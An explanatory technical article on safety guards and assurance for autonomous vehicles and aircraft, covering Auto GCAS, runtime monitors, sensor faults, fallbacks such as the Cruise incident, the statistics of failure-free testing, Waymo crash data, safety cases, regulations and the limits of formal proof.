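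Air Combat Command reports that testing of Auto GCAS ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The US Air Force has used the system since 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) cites the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division as saying that it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by late 2026. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

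Calling an incident a "save" requires a judgement about what would have happened if the system had not intervened. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. There is little doubt about the Arizona flight, since the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was diving steeply.

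This record shows that an automatic guard can work for years in a demanding machine, but it is weaker evidence for guards on cars. Mountains don't move, surveyors can map them in advance, and there is nearly always open sky above them. In traffic, the guard has to find the obstacles itself, and any escape route may contain another person.

### The aviation standard

ASTM F3269 is the aviation standard for such designs. ASTM International published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it to aircraft systems in general in 2021. It describes an architecture in which a safety monitor watches a complex function and switches to a recovery function if the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits. Manufacturers can then concentrate the strictest verification on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, but they still have to work out the recoverable set for their own aircraft.

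Aviation had long combined components in this way. Sha describes an autopilot certified to the highest level of software safety that takes commands from a guidance system certified two levels lower, because the guidance system is too complex to certify any higher. The simple part must then meet most of the safety requirement. Hobbs and colleagues give the limit for catastrophic failures in commercial aviation as one in a billion flight hours. If the complex function makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, the guard must correct all but one in a million of these errors.

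Tests alone can hardly establish that a guard is reliable enough. If the tests were representative, the 1,670 successful recoveries of Auto GCAS show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.18%, or one in 560. To show a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million recoveries without a failure, so the guard has to be simple enough to prove correct.

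### When the guard believes a faulty sensor

The proof of a guard assumes that the guard receives the machine's correct state. Suppose the braking vehicle's sensor reports a gap of 11.414 m when the true gap is 8.414 m. The guard permits one more cycle of acceleration, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 5.5 m/s (20 km/h), even though the guard followed its rule. If the planner uses the same sensor, it makes the same error, and the guard cannot correct the planner. A perception contract can add a margin for errors of known size, but not for an obstacle that the sensor misses.

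A guard that receives false data can also create a danger. Cousot (2009) cites an airliner in which a faulty unit sent very high, random values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. A high angle normally means that a stall is close, so the flight control computers pitched the nose down, by up to about 8.5 degrees. The aircraft lost up to 650 ft before the crew recovered it. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor.

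The Auto GCAS requirements forbid a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, because with a faulty navigation system, for example, the aircraft might roll upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot therefore loses the protection when such a subsystem fails. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS, which Taiwan had ordered but not yet installed. According to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), he pointed out that the system takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed.

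Giving the guard its own sensors helps, especially if they work on a different principle from the planner's. However, the guard will sometimes detect an obstacle that the planner does not, or the reverse, so the designers must decide in advance which result the system should act on.

### Machines that cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in a safe place as a car or helicopter usually can, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace as its fallback. For spacecraft, they suggest a set of safe orbits. For a spacecraft near another one, they calculate two kinds of safe end state that need no thrust. It can stay a fixed distance ahead of or behind the other craft on the same orbit, or follow an ellipse that never comes too close to it.

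In practice, a system may not be able to stay in these states indefinitely. A slight disturbance can push a spacecraft off its safe orbit, so it needs a controller to bring it back, which uses fuel. A circling aircraft eventually has to land. Its recoverable set must therefore contain only states with enough fuel to reach a runway, and the proof must assume that the runway will be available. The delivery drone that needed 10% of its battery to reach clear ground has the same problem.

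Fallbacks can also interfere with other parts of the machine. In the car that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues described, emergency braking interfered with the steering. Engineers who verify a fallback in isolation can easily miss such an effect.

### Too many interventions

Suppose a car's guard checks for danger ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a million. It will then cause an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours. If a real emergency occurs every 1,000 hours, there will be about 36 false alarms for each real emergency. Passengers will complain, and drivers behind may run into the car.

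When a guard intervenes needlessly, people loosen it. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off. In Tempe, Uber suppressed emergency braking for a second to avoid false alarms. The Auto GCAS developers addressed the problem openly by providing a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for low flying, so pilots can temporarily accept less protection without losing all of it. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, for which a false alarm does little harm but trapping a person is serious.

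A guard also reduces performance when it raises no false alarms, because it must be designed for the worst case. Suppose the braking vehicle approaches a bend with only 12 m of free road visible. A guard designed for braking at 5 m/s² permits 10.3 m/s (37 km/h). One designed for 3 m/s², in case the road is wet, permits only 8.0 m/s (29 km/h), even on a dry day. Measuring the road surface can recover some of this speed, but the proof must then include the measurement.

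Designers can compare guards by how often they intervene, how much they change the command, and how large a set of states they leave to the planner. The number of interventions alone is ambiguous because it may be low when the planner is good or when the guard misses dangers, and it rises when a new planner drives closer to the limits.

### A fault without an obvious response

Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a vehicle no longer brakes as well as required, but cannot determine how the vehicle should respond. The vehicle could brake earlier, stop, or continue only in less hazardous conditions. The right response depends on where the vehicle is and what it is carrying, and the chosen fallback needs its own verification.

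Some of these decisions can be made in advance. The braking proof holds for any positive braking value, so the guard can switch from the rule for 5 m/s² to the stricter one for 3 m/s² when it detects weak brakes. But the switch can come too late. At 10 m/s with weak brakes, the vehicle needs 16.7 m to stop. If the gap is 12 m when the fault appears, the vehicle is outside the new recoverable set, and no fallback based on braking will prevent the collision. To cover this case, the vehicle must keep the longer distance even before a fault appears.

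### The collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from the company Cruise. The taxi braked but ran into her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 ft (6 m) at up to roughly 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

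According to Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, for which it was designed to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was. The company's owners commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the woman's legs were visible to one of the taxi's cameras throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them as a person.

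Pulling over is often the right fallback, because a car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor scrape may cause another accident and block ambulances. But the taxi had already reached the safest state available when it stopped, and the fallback moved it out of that state. A proof that the manoeuvre avoids all detected obstacles would not have prevented this, because the software had no record of a person under the car.

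Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that they would remain stationary after a collision of this kind. The change is sensible and reflects a general rule that, after an unexplained impact, a machine should not move until someone has established what it hit. The rule has exceptions, since a car that stops on a level crossing must leave. A fallback therefore needs the same hazard analysis as any other command.

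### What a remote operator can add

A remote operator may help with faults that the on-board guard cannot evaluate, but only if there is enough time to respond. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator needs 2 seconds to understand the scene and react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return. A car at 10 m/s travels 23 m before it starts braking and another 10 m before it stops. An on-board guard with a delay of 0.1 seconds can stop the car in 11 m. The on-board guard must therefore prevent the collision, and the proof that it does so must hold even when the radio link fails.

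An observer without controls can do even less. The instructor's calls in Arizona had no effect on an unconscious student. NOWnews reports that in a similar incident in Taiwan in December 2025, the pilot woke after several calls from another pilot and pulled up at about 6,000 ft. No safety argument should depend on calls waking the pilot.

The operator becomes useful once the machine can wait. People are much better than current software at recognising that a police officer wants the car to turn round, or that a passenger is ill. In San Francisco, an operator who saw the right camera picture while the taxi stood still might have kept it there, if the taxi had needed permission to move. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, the first video that reached Cruise's staff showed the impact but not the dragging, so they did not immediately know what had happened.

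Waiting also has limits when one person looks after many machines. If 20 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, the operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, and about two in three requests have to wait. Requests also tend to come at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights failed, and Waymo's driverless taxis sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waiting was a cautious fallback for each car, but a proof about a single car does not cover the effects of a whole fleet stopping at once.

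## Tests, operating records and the safety case

The proof for the braking vehicle assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and that the computer decides every 0.1 seconds. Mathematics cannot establish such facts about a physical machine, so engineers have to test them. A single assumption is usually much easier to test than the safety of the whole machine. If the brakes fall short on one stop in 1,000, a test driver will probably discover it within a few thousand stops, which take some weeks. An accident that happens once in 100 million miles will almost certainly not occur in a test of that length.

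### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for n hours without any failure is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a failure-free test, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n hours of testing without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour, because at any higher rate there was a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The 0.18% limit for Auto GCAS came from this rule, with 1,670 recoveries in place of hours.

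| To show that the rate is below | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| one weak braking in 1,000 stops | 3,000 stops |
| one accident per million hours | 3 million hours, or 342 years |
| one accident per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

Testing many copies at once shortens the test. A thousand vehicles can accumulate 3 million hours in about four months, but they would still need 342 years to accumulate the hours in the last row.

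Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A computer that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be about 114 years.

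Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the errors already removed in an earlier experiment on six programs and estimated that finding enough of the remaining errors by testing could take far too long. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But each successive error causes failures more rarely, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

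Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer knows only that a program has run for t hours without failure, and initially considered every failure rate equally plausible, the probability that the program survives another s hours is t/(t + s). On these assumptions, a program that has run for a year without failure has only a 50% chance of surviving the next year.

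Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. The distance grows if anyone dies during the test:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for the same conclusion |
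|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Injury rates take fewer miles to assess because injuries are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that an autonomous vehicle's rate is no higher.

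### What a software update does to the count

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant. In a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and states the condition that neither the system nor the way people use it may change. Every update makes the old results partly obsolete, as the repairs to the Remote Agent did. Strictly speaking, a company that updates its cars every month therefore never finishes the test.

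Starting again from zero after each update would waste good evidence, however, because most of the software is usually unchanged. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a way to count part of the earlier evidence, using conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a few beliefs that can be defended, and the method assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit them. In the paper's example, a car has driven through the winter and now has to drive in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In the published calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure replace about 120 summer ones.

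That exchange rate is better read as an illustration than as a result to rely on. For 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, the paper gives about 90% as the lowest possible confidence in the summer claim, but one set of beliefs that meets all the paper's stated conditions gives only 85%. The example also covers only a change of season, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

A proof can enter the calculation in the same way. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine road testing with evidence from design and verification. Suppose that proofs and reviews make an assessor 90% confident that a car's software contains no error that could kill anyone. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% belongs to a failure rate λ just above the human one, because a failure-free test is most likely to overlook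 such a rate. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

0.9/(0.9 + 0.1·e^(−λn))

| Confidence before the test | Miles without a death to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 270 million |
| 80% | 143 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

A good proof can thus save 200 million miles of testing, provided that the 90% figure accounts for the assessor's doubts about the brakes, the sensors and other people's behaviour. These doubts are usually much larger than any doubt about the mathematics.

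The quality of the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a guard that makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, of which two are false alarms and two are missed dangers. These numbers support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate of missed dangers is below about one in 7,900. If the log records only "four errors", all four may have been missed dangers, and the limit rises to one in 5,500. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious analyses of such coarse logs can produce dangerously optimistic claims. They also point out that a guard's interventions are as hard to score as the "saves" of Auto GCAS, because analysts have to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

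### Making rare events common

Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, but in an ordinary simulation nearly all of them are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour common in the simulation, then weights the results to correct for the change.

Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out in front of the car, and the car fails to stop for one in 100 of those who do. The true risk is one collision per million pedestrians, so an ordinary simulation needs about 100 million encounters to produce 100 collisions. Now let every second simulated pedestrian step out. This is 5,000 times too many, so each collision counts as only 1/5,000 of a collision. The simulation produces 100 collisions in 20,000 encounters, and the estimate is

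100 × (1/5,000)/20,000 = one in a million

The answer is the same but takes a 5,000th of the work. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to whole traffic scenes in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to recognise the few moments when an aggressive manoeuvre could cause a crash. Otherwise, these drivers behave like the humans in recorded traffic. The team tested a real car on a track, surrounding it with simulated traffic, and reported that the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic.

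The speed-up does not make the simulator more accurate. If one real pedestrian in 1,000 steps out, the estimate in the example is ten times too low, however many encounters the computer runs. If the simulated pedestrians always walk, no run will contain a child who sprints. Engineers can compare the simulator with the road for frequent events, such as hard braking, but agreement there is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for events nobody has recorded. Salako and Muhammad therefore list a validated simulator among the things these methods typically need.

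Testers hardly need such refinements for a poor driving program. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills checked and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

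### 270 million driverless miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor Waymo announced on 24 September 2026 that by the end of June its taxis had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. It reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

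The more detailed figures that Waymo publishes run to March 2026 and cover 220.6 million miles in five metropolitan areas. The rates and differences it gives imply these numbers of crashes:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| serious injury or death | 3 | 50 |
| any injury | 156 | 863 |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 371 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. With three serious crashes, the 95% range for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, far below 50. The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 340. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, from 139 to 73.

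The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human figures. Police never hear of many minor injuries, so the company raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. The benchmark also adjusts for where in each city the cars drive, but not for the time of day, and it excludes freeways.

Other studies have had similar results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covers 56.7 million miles. Over that distance, suspected serious injuries were 85% lower than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted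 Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), bodily injury claims were 92% lower over 25.3 million miles, and 90% lower when compared with new cars that have modern driver assistance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall than for human drivers. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The institute's analysis is probably the best evidence that the large reduction in injuries does not result from Waymo's choice of analytical method.

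Deaths are still too rare to show whether autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers. At the national average, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, so a fleet with no deaths over that distance could still be nearly as dangerous. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that the vehicles are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads.

The record also combines many versions of the software. Suppose the latest version has driven 5 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 20 injury crashes over that distance, so Waymo would soon notice if the update had made its cars as dangerous as human drivers. But human drivers would have had only about one serious crash, so the new version's own record provides almost no evidence about its rate of serious crashes. The whole record is strong evidence that Waymo has so far been good at releasing safe updates,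 which is a claim about the company more than about its software.

Crash rates can also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses, a problem NHTSA was already investigating. In January 2026 NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, and according to Waymo the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. The car may have complied with the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but NHTSA was investigating whether it should have been driving more cautiously outside a school at drop-off time.

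How much evidence a company should have before it deploys an autonomous system is partly a political decision. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) observes that imperfect cars might improve faster on the road and so save more lives overall, but that their crashes might provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

### A safety case for a campus shuttle

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one large claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can examine. Good safety cases also list defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false. Selvaraj's thesis includes a method for placing formal proofs in such an argument.

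For example, a university wants to run 20 driverless shuttles on its campus, in dry weather, at no more than 10 m/s. The shuttles have the same brakes and guard as the braking vehicle. The claim is that a shuttle does not drive into a person or object standing in its path.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A shuttle that follows the guard's rule every 0.1 s stops in time | machine-checked proof | the model omits something, such as a slope |
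| The guard enforces the rule whatever the planner commands | proof that the guard's code matches the model | the planner can reach the brakes by another route |
| The guard's command takes effect within the cycle | response-time analysis, memory limits on the other cores | a new program on another core exceeds its limit |
| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | 3,000 stops without a shortfall | worn brakes, wet leaves |
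| The sensors overstate the gap by at most 1 m | 30,000 recorded encounters without a larger error | an object or a light that the recordings do not contain |

The guard adds the permitted error of 1 m to its braking distance. The first claim depends on each of the others as a premise, so the conclusion may not hold if any of them fails.

The safety case is weakest on the sensors. By the rule of three, 30,000 encounters without a larger error show only that such errors occur in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. If each shuttle meets 100 people or objects a day, the fleet has 2,000 encounters a day, so the evidence allows for up to one such error every five days. Most of these errors would not end in a collision, but the proof cannot rule one out when they occur. To show that the fleet has fewer than one such error a year, the university would need about 2.2 million encounters without one.

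More proof about the guard would not help. The university could add a sensor that works on a different principle, slow the shuttles so that they need less distance to stop, or fence off the route so that fewer people get in their way. The university would also have to keep the safety case up to date. Topcu and colleagues want assurance arguments to adapt continually as the context changes, in a way that everyone concerned can follow. Here, that means measuring the brakes every month and reopening the safety case when the university resurfaces a road.

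### What the rules ask for

Manufacturers of driverless cars mainly work with four documents, none of which is itself a law. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. Manufacturers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the development must be. Salako and Muhammad (August 2026) give the second edition, from 2018, as the current baseline.

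ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as in Tempe, where the software reported no fault. It calls for measures during design, verification, validation and operation to address the limits of sensors and algorithms. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to components that use artificial intelligence. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be published sooner and with less agreement than a full ISO standard.

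UL 4600 is an American standard organised around the safety case. It sets out what the argument must address but does not prescribe a technology or a number of test miles. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, it explicitly encourages the use of evidence from operation.

Aviation rules are less developed for learned software. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA asks manufacturers to define the conditions in which a network will operate, justify the training data, and show how well the network performs on new inputs. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not machines that decide alone. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal guidance. SAE, the American engineering society, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working on ARP6983, which is meant to give manufacturers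 an agreed process for certifying learned components in aircraft.

The UN's vehicle rules apply in many countries, including those of the EU. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. Under it, the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Drafts of a wider UN regulation on automated driving would require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports from operation.

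A manufacturer can satisfy most of these documents without a formal proof, since they mainly require a convincing argument. That is reasonable, because only tests can support many of the argument's premises. But the assessor then has the difficult job of deciding whether the argument is convincing.

### How far proof can go

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this approach to powerful AI systems in general. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. In the small-scale example of the corridor robot, the table of states is the world model, the dangerous set defines the safety specification, and the search is the verifier.

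Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that its result holds in the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. He accepts that engineers can verify software, but doubts that anyone can model the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, because this would require a theory and measurements of living bodies far more detailed than science can supply.

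Part of this is already explicit in the framework, whose guarantees are stated relative to the world model. The model also doesn't have to be exact, because it can cover a range of values, as in the braking proof, and a ModelPlex monitor can detect when the real vehicle departs from it.

However, the more possibilities a model allows for, the fewer actions the system can take. Under a worst-case model of pedestrians, the car must stay parked, while a model in which pedestrians always follow the rules is sometimes wrong. Dickson's objection is strongest where no useful model lies between these extremes. Such a model probably exists for a campus shuttle, because the danger depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure, but nobody has produced one for an AI system that advises governments or designs medicines.

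Results since 2024 have not settled the dispute, because most of the progress has been in the verifier. VerSAILLE and the pipeline of Hellwig and colleagues, for example, both start from equations of motion already written down. Work on perception addresses the core of Dickson's objection, but it still relies on an idealised scene or on samples to link world and image. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow guarantees that bound the probability of harm. Such a bound requires probabilities for the world model, and if these come from observation, the rule of three applies to them as well.

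### Questions for an assessor

An assessor rarely has time to repeat the proofs, so the most useful questions are about where a proof relies on something outside it.

1. What exactly did the engineers prove, and about which version? The answer should be a formula, a model and a version number. If someone translated the code into the model by hand, the assessor should ask who checked the translation.
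2. Does the proof fail when it should? The engineers can weaken the brakes in the model or remove the guard. If the tool still reports "safe", the assumptions probably exclude every dangerous situation.
3. How does the machine notice that an assumption has become false, and does it then have enough time and space to reach a safe state?
4. How many independent trials support each number? Ten thousand video frames may come from only 50 encounters.
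5. What has changed since the company collected the evidence? This includes the software, the sensors, the season and the streets.
6. Which result would have delayed the release? A company that fixed its criteria before the tests can answer this from its records.
7. What happened each time the guard intervened? The number of interventions alone is not enough to judge either the guard or the planner.
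8. How did the company learn of its last serious error? If a proof or a test revealed it, the process is doing its job. If the company learned of it from an accident, the assessor should ask which claim in the safety case was false, and whether anyone has corrected it.
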